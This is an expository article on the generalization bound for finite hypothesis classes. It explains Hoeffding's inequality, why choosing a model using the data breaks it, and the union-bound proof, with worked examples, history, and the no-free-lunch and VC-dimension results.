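# The generalization bound for finite hypothesis classes, and why it ignores the learning algorithm and the data

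## Training error, true error and choosing a model after seeing the data

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest in statistical learning theory applies when a training procedure picks a model from a finite list of candidates. The limit depends only on the length of the list, the number of training examples, and the probability of failure that the user will tolerate. The theorem is very general because the limit does not depend on the training procedure, the source of the data, or the particular examples drawn. This generality also makes it weak, because the list for a neural network is so long that the limit usually exceeds 100% error and is therefore uninformative.

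The theorem uses a few definitions and one fact about averages. Most of what follows explains why that fact alone is not enough to prove it.

### The setting

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with a newcomer to an island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya in the market will be tasty. The newcomer buys n papayas, notes the colour and softness of each, tastes them and records which are tasty. Each papaya gives one example, with an input x (colour and softness) and a label y (tasty or not). The n examples form the training sample, S.

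Learning theory assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from a probability distribution D. D can be any distribution, and the learner does not know it. Future examples must also come from D, a condition that often fails in practice. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically. The guarantees below do not cover such cases.

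A hypothesis h is a prediction rule, a function from inputs to labels. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner can choose from, and the learner must fix H before seeing the sample. For papayas, H might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between a and b and the softness between c and d". A loss function scores each prediction with a number between 0 and 1. The usual choice for yes/no labels is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the fraction of predictions that are wrong.

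Three quantities come out of this:

- The training error (or empirical risk) of h is its average loss on the sample, L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).
- The true error (or population risk) of h is its expected loss on a fresh example from D, L(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)].
- The generalization gap of h is the true error minus the training error, L(h) − L̂(h).

A rule that is wrong about 8 of 100 tasted papayas has a training error of 8%. If it is wrong about 20% of the papayas on the island, the gap between the two errors is 12 percentage points. The newcomer can calculate any rule's training error but not its true error, which depends on the unknown D, so the natural strategy is to choose a rule by its training error. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is any procedure that returns a hypothesis with the lowest training error in H. If several hypotheses tie, it may return any of them.

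### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose the newcomer arrives with a rule already in mind, say "soft papayas are tasty", and uses the sample only to check it. The losses of this rule on the n papayas are n independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean L(h). The training error is their average, so its expected value is the true error. With the zero-one loss, this is the same as estimating a coin's bias from n tosses.

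Any particular average will miss the true value by some amount. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how often it misses by much. For every ε > 0,

P(|L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).

The probability is over the random draw of the sample. The true error L(h) is fixed but unknown, and the training error L̂(h) varies from sample to sample.

To prove the bound, let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the losses. For any λ > 0, their average exceeds its mean by at least ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − L(h))) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t) bounds the probability of this by the mean of the first exponential divided by the second. The first exponential is a product of n factors, one per example, and because the losses are independent, its mean is the product of the factors' means. Each of those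 means is at most exp(λ²/8), because Zᵢ − L(h) has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1. So the probability is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for the probability that the average falls below its mean by at least ε, which gives the factor 2.

Seldin stresses that without independence, the conclusion can fail, not just the proof. If you toss a fair coin once and write down the result n times, the average is always 0 or 1, which is 1/2 away from its mean however large n is.

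With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2exp(−5), or about 0.013. The training error of the newcomer's rule is therefore within five percentage points of its true error on all but about 1.3% of possible samples. If the rule is wrong about 12% of the 1,000 papayas, the newcomer can put its true error between 7% and 17% with about 98.7% confidence. Fixing the tolerated probability of failure, δ, and solving for ε gives ε = sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 5% and n = 1,000, ε is 4.3 points. At the same confidence, halving ε requires four times as much data, and reducing it to one point requires 18,445 papayas.

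Abu-Mostafa (2012), in the Caltech lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, calls this "verification" of a hypothesis and distinguishes it from learning. The newcomer had one rule and would have reported its result whatever it was. If the rule is bad, the sample will very probably show it, but the newcomer is still left with a bad rule. Learning starts when the learner uses the sample to choose which rule to keep.

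### A hypothesis chosen because it fits

The same lecture uses coins to show what changes at that point. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, the probability of ten heads is 1/1024, about 0.1%. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the probability that at least one shows ten heads is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, about 62%. Someone who picks out a coin with ten heads and declares it biased would be wrong, because all the coins are fair and a run of ten heads is likely to occur among that many.

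A hypothesis chosen for its low training error can have a much higher true error. Suppose each example is a person who has answered 1,000 yes/no questions by tossing a fair coin for each, and the label is one more toss. Hypothesis number j predicts that the label equals the person's answer to question j, so all 1,000 hypotheses have a true error of 50%. On a sample of ten people, each prediction is right with probability 50%, independently of all the others. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample, and with probability 62% that hypothesis has made none. Averaged over samples, the chosen hypothesis has a training error below 4%, while its true error is always 50%.

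Hoeffding's inequality, with n = 10 and a gap of at least 50 points, gives a probability of at most 2exp(−5), again about 1.3%. This bound is correct for any hypothesis picked beforehand, and even loose, since the actual probability of ten right or ten wrong answers is 2/1024, about 0.2%. For the hypothesis that ERM returns, the actual probability is at least 62%, so applying the inequality to it gives a false bound, too small by a factor of about 46. The probability of such a gap grows with the number of candidates. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the chance that some hypothesis gets all ten people right is about 9%, and with 10,000 it is practically 100%.

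In real hypothesis classes, the lowest training error is usually less misleading than in this one, because similar rules tend to have low training error by chance on the same samples. For this reason, Seldin notes that the richness of the set matters rather than the number of rules in it. But in a rich enough class, the lowest training error can be more misleading than it is with the coins. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorizes the papayas in the sample and calls every other papaya not tasty. Its training error is zero on any sample. If half of the island's papayas are tasty, and no two are exactly alike in colour and softness, its true error is 50%. ERM over a class that contains all such rules may well return the one that memorizes the sample.

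A finite class can also fail this way. In Seldin's example, the learner has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Suppose there are 200 students, the sample consists of 100 random draws from them, and the class contains all 2²⁰⁰ ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the IDs. Some of these hypotheses fit the sample perfectly, so ERM reaches zero training error. At least 100 students are missing from the sample, and the returned hypothesis is wrong on half of them on average, so its expected true error is at least 25%.

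### The step that fails

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a doctoral thesis, writes out the tempting proof in order to take it apart. It has two lines:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, for every hypothesis f, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the gap of f is at most sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).
2. Since this holds for every f, it holds for ĥ, the hypothesis that the learner returns.

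The first line is true, but it concerns an f that stays fixed while the sample varies. The other line does not follow from it, because ĥ depends on the sample. Replacing one papaya with another may change the rule ERM returns.

Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that Hoeffding's proof fails for ĥ because it needs the losses on different examples to be independent. The loss of ĥ on the first example depends on ĥ, which depends on all the other examples. The losses of ĥ on the first and second examples are therefore not independent, and the mean of the product in the proof no longer splits into a product of means.

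Nagarajan gives two more ways to see the mistake. One is to ask what is still random. Treating ĥ as a fixed hypothesis requires fixing the sample that produced it, which leaves nothing to draw. The training error of ĥ on that sample is then a constant, equal to its own mean, so Hoeffding's inequality, applied correctly, compares the training error with itself.

A sample is bad for f if the training error of f on that sample is far from the true error of f. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for each f, the bad samples have total probability at most δ. It doesn't identify these samples, and they may differ from one hypothesis to the next. The learner needs to know that S is not bad for ĥ, which was chosen using S, and the inequality doesn't guarantee this.

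In the problem with the 1,000 questions, each hypothesis has a small set of samples, with probability 1/1024, on which it is right ten times out of ten. These sets overlap only partly, and together they cover 62% of all samples. Whenever the sample falls in one of them, ERM returns a hypothesis for which that sample is bad. The memorizing rule is the extreme case, since every sample is bad for the rule that memorized it. A rule that memorized one batch of papayas has zero error on that batch, but its error on another batch will be close to 50%, as Hoeffding's inequality implies.

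### Checking on fresh data

The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the inequality does apply to a hypothesis learned from a training set independent of the data used to estimate its error. The newcomer can learn a rule from one batch of papayas and then measure its error on a second batch that wasn't used to choose it. The rule doesn't depend on the second batch, so 1,000 held-out papayas give the same 4.3-point margin at 95% confidence as before, however the newcomer arrived at the rule.

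Held-out data has limits. Labelled examples cost money, and most practitioners would rather train on them. Using held-out data to choose a model also biases the estimate of that model's error. Seldin gives the example of a method that predicts from the K most similar past cases, where the user tries many values of K and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error. The held-out error is an unbiased estimate of the true error for each K separately, but for the winning K it is too optimistic on average, for the same reason as with the coins. Nagarajan also observes that a good held-out score establishes that the model generalizes but doesn't explain how training on S alone could have produced such a model.

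A guarantee based on S itself must hold even though ĥ was chosen using S. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, for each hypothesis separately, most samples are good. The guarantee requires most samples to be good for every hypothesis in H at once, which is called uniform convergence. It then covers ĥ however the learner chose it, because ĥ is in H. The 200 students show that the old margin of sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) is too small for this stronger guarantee. With 2²⁰⁰ hypotheses and 100 draws, some hypothesis always fits the whole sample and is wrong about every other student. The margin therefore has to widen as the class grows.

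## The bound for a finite class and its proof

For a finite class, the number of hypotheses determines how much wider the margin of error must be than for a single hypothesis. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

### Uniform convergence

Hoeffding's inequality and the guarantee that the learner needs differ only in where the words "for every hypothesis" stand:

- Hoeffding's inequality: for every h in H, P(|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.
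- Uniform convergence: P(for every h in H, |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

If "for every hypothesis in H" comes outside the probability, each hypothesis can have its own set of bad samples, as with the coin-toss questions. If it comes inside, there is a single set of bad samples with probability at most δ, and on any other sample every hypothesis in H has a training error within ε of its true error. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between training error and true error in H is at most ε.

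A class H has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ above zero, some sample size is large enough that, whatever the distribution D is, with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in H has a sample error within ε of its true error. This sample size doesn't depend on D, so a learner who knows H, ε and δ can work out how many examples to collect without knowing anything about D.

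### The proof

**Theorem.** Let H be finite, let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let the sample be n independent draws from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

**Proof.**

1. Take any ε > 0. For each h, let B(h) be the set of samples on which the training error of h is more than ε away from its true error. Since h does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and P(B(h)) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).
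2. Uniform convergence fails exactly when the sample falls in at least one of the sets B(h). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). There are |H| events here, so the probability of failure is at most 2|H|exp(−2nε²).
3. Set 2|H|exp(−2nε²) = δ and solve for ε. Dividing by 2|H| and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2|H|/δ), so ε = sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

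The proof does not refer to the returned hypothesis ĥ, and the bound applies to ĥ only because ĥ is in H. The proof gives every hypothesis an equal share, δ/|H|, of the allowed failure probability, but any shares that add up to δ would work.

The union bound does not require the events to be independent. If they overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once, so the theorem remains true but can be loose. For example, the probability that at least one of the 1,000 coin-toss questions gets a perfect score is 62%, but the union bound gives 98%. Hoeffding's inequality adds more slack. At n = 10 and δ = 5%, the theorem's bound on the gap is 73 points, although no gap in that problem can exceed 50. For the 200 students and their 2²⁰⁰ hypotheses, the bound is 84 points after 100 draws. Both bounds are correct but too large to be useful, as they should be, since ERM returns misleading hypotheses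 in both problems.

### What ERM gets

The theorem bounds the gap of the returned hypothesis. A learner also wants to know whether another hypothesis in the class would have been much better. Let h* be a hypothesis with the lowest true error in H. The lecture notes *Application* (Goel, 2025) compare it with ĥ by adding and subtracting the two training errors:

L(ĥ) − L(h*) = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*)] + [L̂(h*) − L(h*)].

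Under uniform convergence, the outer brackets are at most ε each. The middle bracket is at most zero because ERM returns a hypothesis with the lowest training error. So the true error of ĥ is at most 2ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class. If a procedure only gets within η of the lowest training error, the same sum gives a bound of 2ε + η.

Sutherland tightens the bound slightly. The proof requires only that no hypothesis in H has an empirical risk far below its true risk, and that h* doesn't have one far above. The union bound then covers |H| + 1 one-sided events instead of the theorem's 2|H|. This reduces the logarithmic term by at most ln 2, which hardly matters next to ln|H| for a large class.

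Goel applies the theorem to a spam filter. The class contains 5,000 rules, one for each word in a dictionary, and each rule marks an email as spam if the email contains its word. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the learner needs ln(2 × 5,000/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 2,440, labelled emails. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those emails then has a true error at most five points above its training error, and at most ten points above the true error of the best rule in the class.

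### A faster bound for a perfect fit

If some hypothesis in H has zero true error (the realizable case), ERM with the zero-one loss returns a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample. Its true error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For the proof, call a hypothesis bad if its true error is above ε. A bad hypothesis is right on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it is right on all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any bad hypothesis is right on all n examples is at most |H|exp(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

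The proof covers every hypothesis with zero training error, in any finite class, and doesn't use realizability. Realizability only ensures that ERM will find such a hypothesis.

The margin now shrinks like 1/n and no longer like 1/√n. To halve it, the learner needs twice as much data, where the general theorem demands four times as much. With the 5,000 keywords, a guarantee of 5% takes 231 emails in place of 2,440. (No single keyword is likely to separate spam perfectly, so this is only an illustration of the rates.)

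Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the realizable argument only rules out that a bad hypothesis makes no mistakes by luck, and doesn't estimate the error of every hypothesis to accuracy ε. A single mistake is enough to eliminate a hypothesis, and one with a true error of 1% makes its first mistake after 100 examples on average. Telling a true error of 49% from one of 50% is far harder. The training error of either rule fluctuates by about 50/√n percentage points, and it takes thousands of examples to bring that below one point. Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover rules with errors near 50%.

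In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) discuss the tradeoff between the faster and slower kinds of bound for linear classifiers. They observe that the slower kind still gives an accurate estimate of the true error when nothing in the class fits the data, because of noise or because the target lies outside the class. They also mention results of Vapnik for intermediate cases, where the required sample size shrinks as the observed error rate does.

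### Why the logarithm, and why bits

The bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one hypothesis's error on the sample differs from its true error by more than the margin falls exponentially with n, so a few more examples are enough to cover many more hypotheses. At a margin of five percentage points, each doubling of the class requires ln 2/(2 × 0.05²), or about 139 more examples. When Goel replaces the single keywords with pairs of keywords, the class becomes 2,500 times larger, about 12.5 million rules, and the required number of emails rises from 2,440 to about 4,000.

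ln|H| is also proportional to the number of bits needed to identify the hypothesis the learner picked. If we number the hypotheses from 1 to |H| before seeing the data, we can identify the chosen one by sending its number, which takes log₂|H| bits, and ln|H| is about 0.69 times that. A keyword from the dictionary takes about 12 bits and a pair about 24. Zhao calls ln|H| the description cost of selecting one member of the class.

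In the *Occam's Razor* chapter of their textbook on computational learning theory, Kearns and Vazirani connect this with data compression. Suppose two people have the same n inputs, and one wants to send the other the n yes/no labels, which takes n bits. If a hypothesis in H fits every label, the sender can send its number instead, and the receiver can recover the labels by applying the hypothesis to the inputs. Leaving δ aside, the faster bound equals 0.69 times the length of the compressed message divided by the length of the original. If a class of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses contains one that fits 10,000 labels, the compressed message is 100 bits and the bound is about 0.7%. The students' 2²⁰⁰ hypotheses need a 200-bit message for 100 labels, and the bound is above 100%.

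Such compression is unlikely to arise by chance. If the labels are fair coin tosses, a given hypothesis fits all n of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A class whose members are numbered with b bits has at most 2^b hypotheses, so it contains a perfect fit with probability at most 2^(b−n). When b is well below n, a perfect fit is therefore evidence of a real pattern.

The theorem does not prove Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two theories that fit, though people often take it as a proof. A class of 1,000 complicated rules gets the same bound as a class of 1,000 simple ones, because each rule can be identified by its position in the list, and that number is short whenever the list is short. Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, accordingly defends only a qualified version of the razor, in which simplicity is a property of the class and not of the individual hypothesis.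 The essay *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also objects to treating such theorems as a proof of the razor.

### Two cases

Suppose a team has trained 1,000 models and wants to keep the one with the lowest error on 10,000 held-out examples. The class H is the list of 1,000 models, and the held-out set plays the part of the sample. This is legitimate because the team fixed the list without using the held-out examples. With δ = 5%, the margin is

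sqrt((ln 1,000 + ln 40) / 20,000) = sqrt((6.91 + 3.69) / 20,000) ≈ 0.023.

So all 1,000 held-out errors are within 2.3 points of the true errors, with 95% confidence. If the winner is wrong on 8% of the held-out examples, its true error lies between 5.7% and 10.3%, and none of the other 999 models has a true error more than 4.6 points lower than the winner's. For a single model the margin would have been 1.4 points, so choosing among 1,000 widens it by less than one point. With a million models it would be only 3.0 points. If a team looks at the scores and trains another model in response, the calculation doesn't cover that model, because it depends on the held-out data.

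The second case is a neural network with one million parameters, trained on 50,000 examples. The parameters are real numbers in theory, but a computer stores each of them in a fixed number of bits, so, as Sutherland notes, every class that anyone uses in practice is finite. With 32 bits per parameter, the network has 32 million bits and H contains at most 2^32,000,000 hypotheses ("at most" because different settings of the parameters may compute the same function). Then ln|H| is about 22.2 million, and the margin at δ = 5% is

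sqrt((22,180,710 + 3.69) / 100,000) ≈ 14.9.

That is 1,490 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous. The value of δ makes almost no difference, because even a failure probability of one in a billion would add only about 21 to the 22 million. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples, 22,000 times as many as the learner has. Even reducing it to 1, the point at which the theorem begins to exclude any error rates, would take 11 million.

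Even if the network fits its training data perfectly, the faster bound gives no useful guarantee. It comes to 22,180,713/50,000, or about 444, which is worse than 14.9. The two bounds are equal at a margin of about one half, and the faster one is better only below that. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 with the faster bound would still take about 222 million examples.

Storing parameters at lower precision tightens the bound only modestly, because the margin depends on the square root of ln|H|. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, gives the example of a trained network whose parameters can be rounded to 8-bit integers with almost no loss of performance on the training set. That divides ln|H| by four but the margin only by two, so the margin for the million-parameter network is still about 7.4. At one bit per parameter it would be 2.6. The bound is weaker for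 larger networks. By Sutherland's calculation, a 100-megabyte network needs about 28 billion examples to show, at 50% confidence, that ERM comes within 20 points of the best network in the class.

Some of this excess comes from the union bound. Sutherland observes that if one parameter changes by 0.00001, the proof adds the new network's full failure probability to the total, although the new network makes almost the same errors as the old one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give an example where the excess can be calculated, the class of linear rules over d yes/no features. There are at least 2^(d(d−1)/2) such rules, so the sample size from the finite-class bound grows with d². The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, is at most d + 1, and it yields a sample size that grows only in proportion to d. For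 100 features, ln|H| is at least 3,400, while the VC dimension is at most 101.

### Where the bound comes from

An early result on uniform convergence is the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem of 1933. It states that as the sample grows, the observed frequencies of the events "x is at most a" on the real line approach their probabilities for every a at once. In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a general theory that covers other classes of events. They had their results in draft in July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. *In hindsight*, Bottou's 2013 commentary on the 1968 note, finds the note's purpose stated in its introduction, where Vapnik and Chervonenkis call a uniform law of large numbers "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

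The 1971 paper, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, deals with classes of events and asks when the observed frequencies of all of them approach their probabilities together. To get from there to learning, take for each hypothesis the event that it makes a mistake. The classes may be infinite, so counting their members is no use. Vapnik and Chervonenkis count the different ways in which a class can divide a sample instead. They write m(r) for the largest number of different subsets that the events can pick out from r points, and prove that for n ≥ 2/ε² the largest difference between frequency and probability exceeds ε with probability at most

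4 m(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

There are infinitely many events of the form "x is at most a", one for each a, but their m(r) is only r + 1, and the paper obtains the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem as a special case. A finite class can't pick out more subsets than it has members, so m(2n) ≤ |H|, which gives a bound for finite classes. Because its exponent is weaker, this bound requires about 16 times as many examples as the one proved directly.

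Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached learning from computer science. He calls a class of programs learnable if some algorithm, running in polynomial time, returns with high probability a program that is almost always right, whatever distribution the examples come from. His main probabilistic tool is a lemma about an urn of marbles. If the urn contains S kinds of marble in unknown proportions, then with probability above 99%, the kinds seen in 200(S + ln 100) draws make up at least 99% of the urn. For ten kinds, that is about 2,900 draws. The number of draws grows in proportion to one over the permitted error, as in the realizable bound. The realizable bound gives the same kind of guarantee for ten kinds with only about 1,150 draws, if the hypotheses are the 2¹⁰ possible sets of kinds.

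Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth then combined the two lines of work. Their 1987 paper, *Occam's razor*, showed that a class is learnable in Valiant's sense whenever a polynomial-time method can find a nearly smallest hypothesis consistent with the observations. In 1989, they stated the realizable finite-class bound as a theorem with the short proof given above, and credited it to the 1987 paper and a 1982 book by Vapnik.

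### Low training error is a separate matter

The theorem bounds the difference between a hypothesis's sample error and its true error, but not the size of either. If the 1,000 coin-toss questions are put to 10,000 people instead of ten, the margin is 2.3 points, as for the 1,000 trained models, so with 95% confidence every hypothesis in the class is wrong on at least 47.7% of the sample. Uniform convergence holds even though the class is useless for prediction. *Basics of generalization theory* makes the same point about classes in general: most of the hypotheses may do terribly on the sample, and the union bound only ensures that they will do about as badly outside it.

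The guarantee on the error of ĥ is the sum L̂(ĥ) + ε. A larger class may contain a hypothesis with lower training error, but it also raises ε. With 2,440 emails, going from single keywords to pairs raises ε from 5.0 to 6.4 percentage points. The best pair therefore has a stronger guarantee only if its training error is more than 1.4 points lower than that of the best single keyword, and the theorem does not determine whether it will be.

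The theorem also doesn't help find the hypothesis. The spam filter's learner can try all 5,000 keywords, but no computer will ever try 2^32,000,000 networks. Bottou credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis's later work with dividing arguments about learning into three parts: how well the class can approximate the target, how reliably the sample identifies a good member of the class, and how hard the computation is. The finite-class bound belongs to the second part.

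## What the bound depends on, and in what sense it ignores the rest

The finite-class bound sets the margin between training error and true error at sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)). The margin depends only on the size of the class |H|, the number of examples n, and the tolerated failure probability δ. With 5,000 rules, 1,000 papayas and δ = 5%, it is 7.8 percentage points. It stays 7.8 points if we change the island (the distribution), the way of choosing among the rules (the training procedure), or the batch of 1,000 papayas (the sample), and in this sense the bound ignores all three.

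### Three kinds of independence

The margin has three properties:

- Distribution-free. The theorem holds for every D, and D does not appear in the margin. Papayas whose taste follows perfectly from their colour get the same margin as papayas whose taste is a coin toss.
- Algorithm-independent. The theorem covers all members of H at once, so it covers any procedure that returns one of them. The newcomer may use ERM, pick a favourite by eye or draw a rule from a hat.
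- Sample-independent. A learner can calculate the margin before buying a single papaya, and nothing about the papayas can then raise or lower it.

The guarantee on the true error still depends on the distribution, the procedure and the sample, because it includes the training error. The theorem also assumes independent draws, a loss between 0 and 1, and a class fixed in advance.

A margin that holds for every learning procedure must hold for the worst one, which always returns the hypothesis in H with the largest gap. Nobody could run this procedure without knowing D, but it is still a function from samples to members of H, so the guarantee includes it. Therefore, except on a fraction δ of samples, an algorithm-independent margin must be at least as wide as the largest gap in the class, which is what uniform convergence requires.

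*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) classifies bounds by their assumptions. A bound is agnostic if it assumes nothing about the data distribution D, and realizable if it assumes that the algorithm can always fit the sample perfectly. The weakest assumption about the algorithm is that it returns a member of H. Bounds that assume only this may give every hypothesis the same margin (uniform) or different margins (non-uniform). Bounds also differ in whether their value depends on the training sample. The following table gives examples of each kind.

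| | Same margin for every hypothesis | Margin varies with the hypothesis | Bound uses properties of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every sample | finite-class bound, VC bound | bounds with weights fixed in advance | uniform stability bounds, for procedures whose output barely changes when one example is removed |
| Value depends on the sample | Rademacher bounds, based on how well the class fits random labels | sample-dependent versions of the weighted bounds | margin bounds, based on how decisively the returned hypothesis classifies the sample |

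The finite-class bound makes the fewest assumptions of these bounds. The faster bound for a perfect fit is a borderline case because it assumes a procedure that reaches zero training error. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that, by a strict reading of their definitions, it should count as algorithm-dependent. They also report that bounds that make more assumptions perform better empirically.

### The advantage of leaving things out

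A learner can easily know everything the finite-class bound depends on. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, notes that the learner controls the class and the loss and can easily observe the number of examples, so it can be sure that the bound applies to its problem. A margin that depended on D would require knowing D or estimating it from the sample, and one that depended on the learning procedure would require analysing that procedure. The team in the last section that chose among 1,000 trained models, for example, did not have to explain how it had trained any of them.

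The guarantee is, in Sutherland's words, "extremely worst-case". If the learner knows more about D, a better bound may be available, and bounds for one fixed distribution use such knowledge. But no bound that uses only |H|, n and δ can be much better.

The coin-toss questions show why. Each question defines a walk that goes up one step for every person whose label the question predicts correctly and down one step for every mistake. After n people, the question's gap is the height of its walk divided by 2n. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*, study the highest of d independent walks like these for a different problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly follows the advice of one of d experts. The expected height of the highest walk is at most sqrt(2n ln d), and the ratio of the expected height to this bound tends to 1 as first n and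 then d goes to infinity. Dividing the bound by 2n gives sqrt(ln d/(2n)), which is the finite-class margin without the δ term. Even the factor of 2 in the denominator is therefore the best possible.

The agreement is already good at moderate sizes. With 1,000 questions and 10,000 people, the theorem gives a margin of 2.3 points at 95% confidence, and the narrowest margin that would hold is about 2.0 points.

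### No free lunch

In the coin-toss problem, every hypothesis has the same true error, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that in other problems a learner can do much worse than the best possible function. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove, for any learning algorithm and any sample size n below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which some function has zero true error, but with probability at least 1/7 the algorithm returns a hypothesis with true error at least 1/8.

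The proof uses all 2^(2n) ways of labelling 2n inputs:

1. Choose 2n inputs, and let each example be a uniform random draw from them. Toss a fair coin to fix the label of each input.
2. The n draws show the learner at most n of the 2n inputs. A fresh input is therefore one that the learner has not seen with probability at least 1/2.
3. The label of an unseen input is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the sample, so the learner's prediction for it is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over labellings and samples, the true error is at least 1/4.
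4. Some labelling must do at least as badly as the average. For that labelling, the expected true error is at least 1/4.
5. An error cannot exceed 1. If it were at most 1/8 with probability above 6/7, its mean would be below (6/7)(1/8) + 1/7 = 1/4. So it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Hirata (2025), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorem for ML in Isabelle/HOL*, presented a formal version for the Isabelle proof assistant.

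The example of 200 students and their birthdays is the case n = 100. Its expected error of at least 25% appeared earlier as a failure of ERM, but no other procedure would have helped, because the sample contains no information about the students who weren't drawn. The error gets worse with more students. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k) when there are k times as many inputs as examples, so with 1,000 students and 100 draws it is at least 45%.

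The failure depends on both the learner and the distribution. For any such distribution, another learner succeeds, for example one whose class contains only the right function. A larger class can also work: by the faster bound, a learner with 100 draws and a list of 38,000 assignments that includes the right one has an error of at most 1/8 with probability at least 6/7. Knowledge that narrows the 2²⁰⁰ possible assignments to 38,000 is therefore enough, but the learner must have it before the draws.

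Any bound that uses only |H| and n must hold for the class of all labellings of 2n inputs, for which a small error cannot be guaranteed. The finite-class margin for that class is at least sqrt(ln 2), or about 83 percentage points.

In the worst case, larger samples reduce a learner's error above the best in the class no faster than the theorem's rate. Take the class of all labellings of d inputs, so that d = log₂|H|. By a lower bound that Sutherland quotes for the agnostic case, for any learner there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, this excess error is at least sqrt(d/(320n)). For ERM, the finite-class bound limits the excess to sqrt(2 ln|H|/n), ignoring the δ term. The two differ by a factor of about 21, which is large in practice, but both grow with the square root of ln|H| and shrink with the square root of n.

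For large samples, Sutherland builds the hard distributions by putting most of the probability on one input and spreading the rest over the others, so that the sample is likely to miss many of them. These inputs must be rarer when n is larger, so the hard distribution changes with n, and no single distribution has to stay hard as n grows. Valle-Pérez and Louis credit Bousquet and colleagues with the observation that a distribution-free bound therefore traces an envelope over the learning curves of all distributions, and that each curve may have a quite different shape.

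### Shattering and the VC dimension

The proof works for any class that *shatters* some set of 2n inputs, meaning that its hypotheses can produce every yes/no labelling of those inputs. It doesn't matter which labellings the class can produce on other inputs. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the VC dimension is at least 2n, then for every learner there is some distribution on which n examples are too few, even though the class contains a perfect hypothesis for that distribution.

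A few classes show how the count works:

- Thresholds on a line ("tasty if the softness is below a") have VC dimension 1. A threshold can give a single papaya either label, but with two papayas it can never call the softer one tasty and the firmer one not, if softness runs from firm to soft.
- Intervals have VC dimension 2. With three papayas in a row, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.
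- The newcomer's rectangles in colour and softness have VC dimension 4. Given any five papayas, take the leftmost, the rightmost, the lowest and the highest. A rectangle that contains these contains the fifth as well.

If a computer stores each side of a rectangle as a 32-bit number, there are up to 2¹²⁸ rectangles, and ln|H| is about 89. The VC dimension is still 4. This equals the number of parameters, but the two numbers can differ, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example of a class of rounded sine waves with one real parameter and infinite VC dimension.

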